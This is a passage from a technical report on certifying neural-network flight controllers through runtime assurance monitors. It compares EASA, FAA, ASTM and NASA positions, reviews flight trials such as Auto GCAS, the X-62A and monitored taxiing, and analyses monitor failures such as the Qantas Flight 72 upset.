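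*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) describes the same difficulty. Engineers normally turn requirements for the aircraft into requirements for its systems and then for their parts, but these may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. The requirements apply to the network as a whole, and training determines what happens inside it.

The misfit is much smaller at level D, where developers don't have to trace code to low-level requirements or measure structural coverage. They can test the network against its high-level requirements without explaining its weights. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to seek a design where the network needs only level D.

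### Which rules are in force

EASA proposes to replace tracing with learning assurance, which is evidence that a model's data, training and testing justify trust in its behaviour. Engineers have to show, for example, that the training data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that the network performs well on data it was not trained on. They declare those conditions, such as a range of speeds, heights and weather, as the operational design domain (ODD). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, the agency treats the declared domain as a proxy for traceability. Engineers can show that an output occurred in conditions for which they had evidence, even though they can't trace it to a written rule.

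EASA assigns AI systems to four levels according to the role of the human user:

- **Level 0:** the system collects and analyses information without influencing decisions.
- **Level 1:** it helps a person to understand a situation or decide what to do.
- **Level 2:** it decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

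A network that advises a pilot to turn is Level 1. One that moves the elevator while a pilot supervises would probably be Level 2, and the same network with no supervising pilot would be Level 3. These levels are separate from development assurance levels.

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024, with objectives for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The paper is not binding, and EASA writes that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". However, EASA can make parts of learning assurance binding on a particular manufacturer through a special condition, which is a requirement that an authority writes for one product when the general rules don't cover a new feature. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already using its first concept papers this way in certification projects.

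EASA (2026) took comments on Proposed Issue 03 from 3 June to 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 automation and reinforcement learning, the method behind many recent learned controllers. In Issue 02, EASA expected to publish its Level 3 guidance within two years, so the draft came about three months late.

Formal rulemaking began with EASA's notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, the consultation was to last three months, and a second proposal was to follow in 2026.

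Both dates appear to have slipped. The consultation closed in March 2026, about a month later than first planned, and Ryan reported in September that the second proposal was still to come. That proposal matters most for aircraft makers because, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports, it will connect the general specifications to the existing aviation rules.

The FAA has published less detailed material. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and plans but no certification requirements, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. An ACAS Xu network would count as learned AI, and the self-adjusting network on NASA's F-15 as learning AI. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that leaders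 of the two agencies will hold regular reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation. These reviews could bring American and European requirements closer, but they do not create a way to approve a learned controller.

Two industry bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a standard for learned components, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. If authorities recognise it, it could do for those components what DO-178C does for conventional software. EASA planned to draw on it when specifying how manufacturers can meet the agency's objectives. The working group aims to publish the first edition at the end of 2026. That edition concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, would need is due in 2027, so controllers trained that way would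 still lack a suitable standard even if the first edition appears on time.

| Document | Status | Relevance to learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Recognised by the FAA and EASA | Covers all airborne software, but has no method for justifying trained weights |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024, not binding | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
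| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed in March 2026 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026, still to come in September | Will connect the specifications to existing rules |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, not binding | Principles and plans |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | In development, due at the end of 2026 | Mainly supervised learning |

### The ASTM standard for monitored functions

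One published standard deals directly with unproved functions behind a monitor. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes how to build runtime assurance around a "complex function", which can be any component, including a neural network, that has not gone through accepted aerospace development processes. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft and notes that parts of it may suit crewed ones. ASTM lists this edition as active. Like other industry standards, it counts towards certification only where an authority accepts it.

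The standard requires four trusted components, which together form a more detailed version of the simplex architecture:

1. **An input manager** checks the data before the other components use them. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements with each other. If the measured height falls by 30 metres in a second while the measured sink rate is 5 metres per second, at least one of the readings is wrong.
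2. **A safety monitor** continuously evaluates the network's commands, the aircraft's behaviour or both. It must select exactly one source of commands at any time. If there are several fallbacks, it needs a rule for choosing between them.
3. **A switch** passes on the selected command and accepts instructions only from the monitor.
4. **A recovery function**, or fallback controller, has a command ready whenever the monitor selects it, keeps the aircraft within its limits and informs the monitor if it can't provide a command.

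Engineers define a threshold inside the safe set at which the monitor switches to the fallback. To place it, they have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also prevent harmful jolts during the switch, and they should define an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Engineers also have to calculate where the arrangement works. ASTM defines this coverage as

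D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

Each D_RF is the set of situations in which engineers can show before flight that a given fallback works, and each D_M is the set in which they can show before flight that a given monitor detects trouble. Suppose a pull-up works at bank angles up to 30 degrees and a monitor works wherever it has an accurate terrain map. The system then covers flight over mapped terrain at up to 30 degrees of bank. Adding a second fallback that rolls the wings level first could extend coverage to steeper banks. The aircraft may use the system only in the situations it covers.

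The formula can overstate coverage when there are several monitors and fallbacks. Rolling level before pulling up takes extra height, so a monitor designed for the simple pull-up would switch too late at a steep bank. The formula would still count that situation as covered if the monitor can detect the danger and the second fallback can recover when triggered in time. Engineers therefore have to check each monitor together with the fallback it will trigger.

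### The level each component needs

ASTM leaves engineers to set the development assurance level of the trusted components based on how severe the consequences would be if the network failed. If a failure could crash an airliner, all four components would normally need level A. A lower level might be enough for a small drone flying over empty fields.

The network itself gets no assurance level. ASTM presents runtime assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance", which is the usual evidence that engineers developed a component correctly. A manufacturer could use car electronics without aviation records, or software whose source code is unavailable. It could also change the network after certification with little change to the approval, which would make retraining a learned controller much less costly.

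Under the standard, designers "should not use RTA as a substitute for poor complex function design or implementation". But ASTM uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a manufacturer could comply without providing any particular evidence that the network is good.

### NASA's objection

Two researchers working for NASA reached a different conclusion. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, wrote preliminary recommendations to help the FAA and industry develop guidance. They proposed four principles:

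1. The runtime assurance must itself be highly trusted.
2. Its level of assurance must match the worst outcome it is meant to prevent.
3. That level cannot be lower than the monitored system's.
4. Using runtime assurance does not remove any of the assurance obligations on the monitored system.

The fourth principle conflicts with ASTM's. Brat and Pai argue that a manufacturer has to show that the whole aircraft is safe, including any harmful interactions between the network and the monitor. Evidence about the network is a second layer of defence against unforeseen interactions. They also see a difficulty with ASTM's advice against poor design, because an authority needs some assurance objectives to decide whether a design is poor.

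The reliability arithmetic in the previous section supports part of their argument, because even a very trustworthy monitor can't make up for a network that often requires intervention. But it doesn't show that evidence about the network must take the form DO-178C requires. A count of interventions over enough flight hours could provide that evidence, and no one would have to trace the network's weights to requirements.

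If the fourth principle were applied strictly, runtime assurance would add to the usual work rather than reduce it. If the network can't meet DO-178C, adding a monitor would not help until authorities accept another kind of evidence, such as learning assurance. Brat and Pai acknowledge that machine learning poses assurance problems that remain unsolved even with a monitor.

Their other recommendations give an authority more to check than a correct program:

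- The monitor must work in every foreseeable condition, including those that make the network fail. If heavy rain blinds the network's camera, the monitor can't rely on the same camera.
- Engineers must verify that the fallback is safe from any state in which the monitor could call it.
- They must show that the conditions assumed during design match those in which the aircraft actually operates.
- The monitor has to record data for later analysis. Investigators could use these data after an accident, and engineers could look for early signs of one.

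Brat and Pai write that a higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable when the monitor prevents more serious outcomes, although ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable rate in every case.

### How a second component can lower a level

For conventional systems, authorities already accept a compromise between ASTM's position and Brat and Pai's fourth principle. ARP4754, SAE's guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets engineers assign a lower assurance level to a component if a crash would also require an error in another, independent component. Brat and Pai left the relationship between this guideline and their recommendations for later work, but engineers can apply the guideline's rules to a monitored network.

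Engineers start by listing the combinations of development errors that could cause the accident. If an error in one component is enough, that component keeps the full level. If two components must both contain errors, engineers have two options for a catastrophic outcome:

- develop one component to level A and the other to at least level C, or
- develop both to level B.

A component may need a higher level than this if an error in it could do serious harm on its own.

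Suppose an airliner's network commands climbs and descents, and a monitor can switch to a fallback that pulls the aircraft up. The worst outcome is flight into the ground, which the network can cause only if the monitor or the fallback also fails. An error in the switch, however, could by itself leave the aircraft with no commands. An error in the software that measures height could also cause an accident by itself if the network and the monitor both use that software. If the reading is 200 metres too high, the network could command a descent into the ground while the monitor detects no danger.

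| Component | Could an error in it alone cause the crash? | One at A, one at C | Both at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No | C | B |
| Monitor and fallback | No | A | B |
| Switch | Yes | A | A |
| Shared height software | Yes | A | A |

Engineers could also reverse the split, with the network at level A and the monitor at level C, but this would break Brat and Pai's third principle. It would also defeat the purpose of the split, since the network is the hardest component to develop to level A.

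The split with the network at C gives the monitor the most credit, but Level C still includes 62 of DO-178C's 71 objectives. For conventional software, the main savings are easier coverage targets and far fewer checks by independent reviewers. Developers still have to trace the code to low-level requirements, so dropping from A to C does not solve the problem of tracing the network's weights. The manufacturer would need learning assurance or some other evidence that the authority accepts in place of tracing.

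The pull-up must also be gentle enough not to injure passengers, because an error in the network triggers it even if everything else works. If a sudden pull-up could seriously injure passengers not wearing seat belts, the error has a hazardous effect on its own, and the network needs level B. The manufacturer could design a gentler pull-up, but the monitor would then have to intervene at a greater height.

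Finally, the network and the monitor must be independent. Separate teams and computers are not enough if both components rely on the same mistaken assumption. If the network's training simulator and the monitor both assume a stronger pull-up than a heavily loaded aircraft can achieve, the network may descend too fast and the monitor may act too late. Because an error in the aircraft model can affect both components, engineers have to develop the model to level A or check it independently.

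The rules are less strict when the worst outcome is hazardous rather than catastrophic. The monitor and fallback then need level B, and the network may go as low as level D if its errors alone would have only minor effects. At level D, DO-178C does not require the tracing and coverage that cause most of the difficulty. This is probably the easiest way to get credit for a monitor under current standards, but it excludes functions that could crash an airliner.

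An authority may also refuse to reduce the assurance level for learned components. In its first concept paper, published in 2021, EASA expected to exclude networks at levels A and B from its guidance. It also advised against lowering the level of items inside a learned component until there was more experience with the technology. Such a restriction might rule out the split between A and C.

ARP4754 treats development errors differently from random hardware failures. Engineers calculate a failure rate for a computer or sensor but do not assign a probability to a mistake in its software. Littlewood and Rushby proposed multiplying the network's failure rate by the chance of a faulty monitor, but ARP4754 does not directly use such a calculation to assign development assurance levels. A manufacturer could offer the result as supporting evidence, but a low figure would not by itself reduce the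 required level from A to C.

### EASA's credit for a monitor

EASA treats the monitor as a way to cover gaps in the evidence about the network. In Issue 02, EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability (the ability to show people how the system reached a result). EASA calls the additional protection "safety risk mitigation" and sets two objectives for it.

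Under the first, SRM-01, the manufacturer decides whether the remaining risk needs an extra layer of protection. It must consider how fully it has met the other objectives, any experience in service, the AI level and how critical the function is. A network that flies an aircraft is likely to need the extra layer, because the need becomes more likely as either the AI level or the criticality rises.

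The second objective, SRM-02, is to provide that protection. EASA suggests monitoring the network's output, disabling the learned system when necessary and recovering with a traditional backup, which is essentially a simplex architecture. Another option is to let the user switch the learned function off. This could suit a system that gives distracting advice, but a pilot might have too little time to switch it off during a dive near the ground. The manufacturer must include the protection in its safety assessment, and may have to show that it is independent of the network.

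EASA doesn't allow mitigation to compensate for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. Suppose a manufacturer has tested its network thoroughly but can't fully explain why it sometimes descends close to high ground. A monitor and a proven pull-up might make up for the missing explanation, but not for an incomplete safety assessment. If the engineers had assumed flat ground, the network and the monitor could both fly the aircraft into a hillside.

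The agency requires only that the protection match the remaining risk. It does not say how large a gap a monitor can cover, so the manufacturer and the authority would have to settle that for each project.

| | ASTM | Brat and Pai | EASA, Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the network | The usual development evidence is not required | All the usual obligations remain | Gaps in learning assurance and explainability may be acceptable |
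| Level of the monitor | Depends on the harm the network could cause | Matches the worst outcome prevented, and is never below the network's level | Safety requirements follow from the safety assessment |
| Can the monitor replace other evidence? | Yes | No | In part |

Of the three, EASA's approach fits the reliability arithmetic best, because it gives the monitor some credit and still requires evidence about the network. It is also the least predictable for a manufacturer, which can't know how much work the monitor will save until it has negotiated with the agency.

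### Replacing the human overseer

In announcing Proposed Issue 03, EASA described Level 3 operations in which the human user is either remote or not present. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, so EASA has to explain how an aircraft could meet that requirement when nobody on board can monitor the network.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight in the draft. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" is meant to emulate a watchful human.

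Delegated oversight resembles runtime assurance, but the task is much broader. A monitor for the sinking aircraft compares height with sink rate. A human supervisor might also notice smoke, a nonsensical air traffic instruction or a blocked runway. Engineers can write a simple rule for the height limit, but recognising unexpected trouble may require another learned system, which they would also have to justify. A simple monitor could therefore do only part of the supervisor's work.

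The post also describes a credit under which EASA could lower the required assurance level by one if a manufacturer can show that its system improves safety overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case, and the credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. It might help with a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic, but not with a network whose failure could destroy an airliner.

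### Has any authority approved a learned controller this way?

No civil authority appears to have approved a learned controller on the grounds that a monitor limits what it can do. EASA has used special conditions in certification projects involving AI, but it can apply a special condition long before it approves a product. PilotEye, which came closest to such an approval, leaves the avoidance manoeuvre to the pilot.

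Authorities accept monitors around conventional equipment. Brat and Pai give the example of satellite navigation. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time, and with a fifth it can check whether the signals agree. If one satellite sends a faulty signal, the measurements conflict and the receiver warns the crew, who can switch to another means of navigation. However, the satellites and their signals were developed to known specifications and engineers understand how they fail, neither of which is true of a learned controller.

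The F-16's Auto GCAS is a closer match because it takes control of the aircraft. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its main example of runtime assurance, with the pilot as the unassured function. But a pilot's licence is evidence of competence, and the US Air Force approves its own aircraft under military rules. The FAA and EASA therefore don't have to accept a monitor around a neural network just because the Air Force accepted one around trained pilots.

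## Where has runtime assurance been flown, and with what results?

Auto GCAS, which has protected pilots of US Air Force F-16s since late 2014, probably has the longest service record of any runtime assurance system. Trials with neural networks have been much shorter. Learned agents have flown a fighter, but the public accounts give few details of the software that limited them. A safety filter has flown on the same fighter, but with a human rather than a neural network at the controls. Two detailed designs for monitored taxiing have little or no evidence from real aircraft.

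### Auto GCAS

Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* quotes Air Force statistics in which such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system works by predicting its own escape manoeuvre:

1. Find the aircraft's position, and look up the height of the ground around it and along its projected path in a stored terrain map.
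2. Use the aircraft's known performance to predict the path it would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g.
3. Compare this escape path with the terrain.
4. If the escape path is about to touch the ground, take control and fly the manoeuvre. The pilot can override it.

Pilots who pass out under high g stay unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). In a 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, an aircraft would lose about 1,850 metres in those 27 seconds. A student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out this way in an F-16. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began to roll the aircraft level and pull it up, and the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder.

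Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team flew the system for 141 hours before it entered service and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Even if every recovery worked, that would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 530, with 95% confidence. The testers also chose the situations, so the recoveries were not a random sample of real emergencies.

Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The highest count, which The Aviationist attributes to the Air Force in 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s. There seems to be no newer count, although more militaries are adopting the technology. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler carrier jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To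 Install Auto GCAS*. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported on 2 December that Lockheed Martin will supply Israel with a system that can take control of an F-16 and prevent a crash.

The public record counts Auto GCAS's rescues, but it doesn't appear to include a measured rate of nuisance activations per flight hour or a count of crashes the system failed to prevent. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, states that the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision, and designers used the 1.5-second limit described earlier to keep recoveries from annoying pilots. AFRL's figure that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions describes its capability rather than its success rate in service.

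Auto GCAS guards against human error and does not monitor a neural network. Its record is good evidence that a monitor can take control of a fast aircraft and recover it, but pilots rarely need rescuing. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of a fleet of over 3,200 aircraft. If each aircraft flies 8,000 hours, that is about one rescue per million flight hours. In the earlier reliability example, a network with a very trustworthy monitor could need up to five rescues per million hours. A network that needed rescuing once every hundred hours would test the monitor far more often, and perhaps in states that no pilot would get into.

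### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 whose software can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned agents first controlled it in December 2022 and flew it for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, though the flights differed from simulation in some ways.

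DARPA's air-combat programme ran 21 test flights between then and September 2023. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew the X-62A nose to nose with a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop (2024). If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, and a monitor with a total delay of one second would have had almost no margin.

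The agents had to obey the Air Force's training rules for air combat, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they followed all of them. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the pilots never had to take over.

Even if that holds for all 21 flights, it rules out only a takeover rate above about one flight in seven. The flights also did not test a single fixed system, because the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights. A safety pilot's takeover is only one kind of intervention. Software limits can also block or alter an agent's command, but the public accounts do not seem to include how often this happened. An engineer would need that figure to estimate how often the network needs intervention.

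Later flights gave the agents harder tasks. In late 2025, in the Have Remy project, an agent received a simulated missile warning and evaded the missile without pilot action (Defense One, 2026). Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points. The project also tested algorithms that assess how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor might have detected the problem when the small interceptor in the first section flew through its target and entered conditions absent from its training. Lockheed Martin gives no alarm rates for these algorithms.

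In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but doesn't give the number of attempts. A parallel test programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, dealt more directly with runtime assurance. It tested "enhanced safety rules" that prevent an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler doesn't explain how the rules work or how often they intervened.

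### A safety filter on the same aircraft

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes Guardrails, a filter that flew on the X-62A from 9 to 20 September 2024. The filter uses barrier functions to alter the commanded pitch and roll rates when they would take the aircraft past a limit. A human pilot gave the commands and on some runs tried to break the limits. The filter passed all 14 test points, which covered different combinations of limits.

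A hostile pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a bad network, but a network can issue command sequences that a pilot can't, such as reversing from full left to full right ten times a second. Fourteen test points is also a small sample, and the tests don't show how often the filter would interfere with ordinary flying.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) puts a filter around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. The filter's designers developed it on a simple aircraft model, then ran it on a detailed model of the X-62A built from flight data. The detailed model includes time delays, movement along three axes and rotation about them, so it tests whether the filter still works when the aircraft doesn't respond exactly as the simple model predicts.

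### Taxiing with a camera

Engineers at Collins Aerospace built a monitored version of TaxiNet, the camera-based taxiing controller from the section on closed-loop proofs, for a problem set by Boeing in a DARPA programme. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional ways to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the network:

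- **GPS** is the preferred source. The monitor adds up the measured velocity to track the aircraft's sideways movement.
- **Conventional computer vision** looks for the painted line with edge and pattern detection. The monitor uses it when GPS is missing or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS estimate.
- **Inertial sensors** measure acceleration. The monitor relies on them only when the other two are unavailable.

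The order makes sense because of how errors grow. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second in the GPS velocity causes a position error of 3 metres after a minute. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration causes an error of 18 metres in the same time, because the monitor has to integrate acceleration twice to get position.

The system selects the estimate with the highest confidence and predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked. If that point is too far from the centreline, the system commands the aircraft to slow down or stop. Slowing down first can avoid an unnecessary stop on the runway. For example, an aircraft heading 10 degrees off the centreline at 5 metres per second drifts about 2.2 metres sideways before it stops if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At half the speed, it drifts 0.5 metres, and the network has more time to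 correct its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume normal taxiing.

The engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested taxiing at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. Cofer shows runs in which the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe, but does not give tracking errors with or without the monitor. The runs appear to be simulated.

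Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, because a stationary aircraft is usually safe. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so success on the ground is little evidence of how hard it would be to design a fallback for the air.

NASA researchers studied a similar controller with different fallbacks. In their design, the monitor can switch between two neural networks as well as to a conventional controller. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, first ran many simulated taxi runs to find out where each network did well. They then wrote 28 rules for the monitoring tool R2U2, such as these:

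| What the rule concerns | Example |
|---|---|
| Position | An aircraft near the right edge must not keep pointing further right for more than 10 seconds |
| Network output | The estimated position must not freeze for long or jump around |
| Time of day | Taxi only between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Camera | If dirt covers certain parts of the image, change from the first network to the second |
| Switching | Don't switch back and forth too often |

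An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and heading 10 degrees off the centreline travels almost 9 metres sideways in 10 seconds, so a monitor applying the 10-second rule must start counting well before the aircraft reaches the edge. He and Schumann tolerate short violations of most rules because the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms.

The time limit comes from a weakness in the training data. The network learned from images taken at 9:00, and the aircraft's afternoon shadow on the runway disrupted it so much that it effectively stopped working. He and Schumann counted a run as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet (12 metres) from the centreline. Performance began to fall after 14:00, so the rule seems to allow half an hour of taxiing in worsening conditions.

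Switching to the second network could help with dirt on the lens, because that network was less sensitive to it, though worse overall. But the second network is also unproved, so the safety argument then depends on how well the simulations predicted its performance. He and Schumann, like Cofer, do not compare tracking errors with and without the monitor.

### A drone that looks for people

The German Aerospace Center tested a monitor that checks a neural network's operating conditions rather than the aircraft's movement. The network is meant to detect people on a landing pad in images from a camera under an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports on twelve flights of a six-rotor drone in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people.

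The network's operational design domain covered heights from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team deliberately broke at least one of these limits on six of the flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand and compared the network's outputs with the labels.

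| | All test images | Images within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct (precision) | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins that the network found (recall) | 51% | 87% |

Rejecting images outside the domain clearly improved the results, but the network still missed 13% of the mannequins within it. The domain monitor can't detect those misses because it checks height, speed and angle, and all three were acceptable.

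A network that misses a person in one image will probably miss them in the next, because images taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. Taking several images would therefore help less than if misses were independent, in which case the chance of missing the same person in five images would be 0.13⁵, or about one in 27,000.

Getting the better scores also meant discarding many images. The test images contained 684 mannequins, and the network found about 349 of them. Since it found 87% of the mannequins within the domain, at most about 400 were within the domain, so at least 40% were in images that the monitor would reject. This share should be much lower in normal use, because pilots would not break the limits on purpose.

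On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Height, speed and angle were all within the domain, so only a check of the image could reveal the fault. Brightness, colour saturation and contrast barely changed, but the share of the image made up of sharp edges fell from at least 0.1 in the clear images to at most 0.01 in the blurred ones. Any threshold between these values would have classified every image correctly. However, this was one severe fault on one flight, and lighter blur from drizzle or dust could produce values in between.

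Torens and colleagues do not report how often the complete monitor rejected images that the network would have handled correctly, or accepted images on which the network failed. They had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, so it couldn't trigger a fallback. Their design leaves that to a human pilot, who sees the camera image and a warning. The network and the monitor also shared a computer, which would not meet the independence requirement for a certified system. Because the monitor needed an unstable version of the flight-controller software, the team ran that version on a second controller and left the first to fly the drone.

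### What the trials measured

| Trial | Unproved part | Setting | Fallback or protection | Published interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Flight tests, then service since 2014 | Roll level and 5 g pull-up, used in flight | About 1,600 in tests; 15 aircraft saved by 2022 |
| X-62A air combat, 2022–23 | Learned agents | 21 flights | Safety pilots with an off switch | No takeovers by safety pilots |
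| X-62A Guardrails, 2024 | Human pilot | 14 test points in flight | Filter that alters commands, used in flight | All test points passed; no rate |
| X-62A, 2025–26 | Learned agents | Over 100 test points, then 27 intercepts | Safety rules, details not public | None |
| Collins Aerospace taxiing | Badly trained networks | Apparently simulation | Slow down or halt | A few example runs |
| NASA centreline tracking | Two networks | Simulation | The other network or a conventional controller | None |
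| German Aerospace Center drone | Network that detects people | 12 flights | Human pilot, not triggered by the monitor | None |

None of these trials has a published false-alarm rate. Only Auto GCAS and Guardrails have public results from flights in which automatic protection changed what the aircraft did, and in both cases a human was flying.

The flight hours are also far too few for the statistical argument. The 17 hours published for the X-62A cover only the first agents. Even if later flights have brought the total to 200 hours, demonstrating the target for passenger aircraft by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or 15 million times as many. In the example from the section on verifying the monitor, a very trustworthy monitor would reduce the requirement to 600,000 hours without a rescue, which is still 3,000 times the assumed total.

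Auto GCAS has probably flown more than 600,000 hours. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year, they would have flown about 1.4 million hours since late 2014. But those hours show how often trained pilots need rescuing, so a manufacturer can't use them as evidence about a neural network.

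## When does a monitor fail to keep the aircraft safe?

The argument for leaving a network unverified depends on assumptions about the sensors, the aircraft model, the timing and the fallback. If one of them is false, the aircraft can crash even though the monitor's program is correct. Some of these failures have nothing to do with the network, so verifying it would not prevent them, but in others the aircraft's safety depends on the network itself.

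### False sensor data

A monitor can endanger an aircraft by responding to false data. On 7 October 2008, false data triggered a protection function on a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The function was conventional, with no neural network involved, but it works much like a runtime monitor with a fallback action. The aircraft suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

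The function prevents stalls. A wing stalls, and loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack. If the measured angle is too high, the flight control computers lower the nose, whatever the pilots do. The A330 has three air data units, and each supplies its own value for the angle. The computers processed the values as follows:

1. Use the average of the values from units 1 and 2.
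2. If either value is too far from the middle value of the three, ignore both for 1.2 seconds and keep using the last good average.
3. If a value stays wrong for more than 1 second, reject that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the new average of units 1 and 2, even if it has jumped.

This worked for a steady drift, a lasting jump or a single spike. On Flight 72, however, unit 1 sent repeated spikes marked as valid data, probably because it was labelling the values of some quantities as others. One spike, lasting less than a second, started the 1.2-second pause. Another was under way when the pause ended, so the computers accepted it.

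The ATSB describes simulations that reproduced the aircraft's recorded motion. The true angle of attack was 2.3 degrees and the false value was 50.6, so their average was about 26 degrees. One protective function then added 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and another added 6, and the pilots' inputs had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

This was the only known case in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The investigators classed it as a hazardous failure, for which the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The rate is within that limit but about 36 times the manufacturer's target of 10⁻⁹.

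Airbus removed the 1.2-second pause. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* reports that the new software checks the three values for consistency and each value for oscillation, and rejects a faulty unit for the rest of the flight. The original design already had a safeguard below 500 feet, where the stall protection acted only if the angle stayed too high for 2 seconds. Step 3 would reject a faulty unit before then.

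If a neural network had been flying, the protection would have overridden its commands too, so verifying the network would not have helped. Verifying the protection might have helped. Airbus told the investigators that it could not practically test every combination of inputs, but a verifier could have searched for any sequence of false values from one unit that would lower the nose.

### No safe fallback

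A pull-up needs speed as well as height. The most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the speed, and at the stall speed it equals the aircraft's weight. If an aircraft with a stall speed of 50 metres per second is flying at 60, its wings can produce at most (60/50)² = 1.44 times its weight. By the pull-up formula in an earlier section, recovering from a 20-degree dive at that speed takes about 50 metres of height. A monitor that assumed a 2.5 g pull-up would allow only 15 metres. At the stall speed, the wings have no spare lift to bend the path upwards, so the aircraft has to dive first to gain speed.

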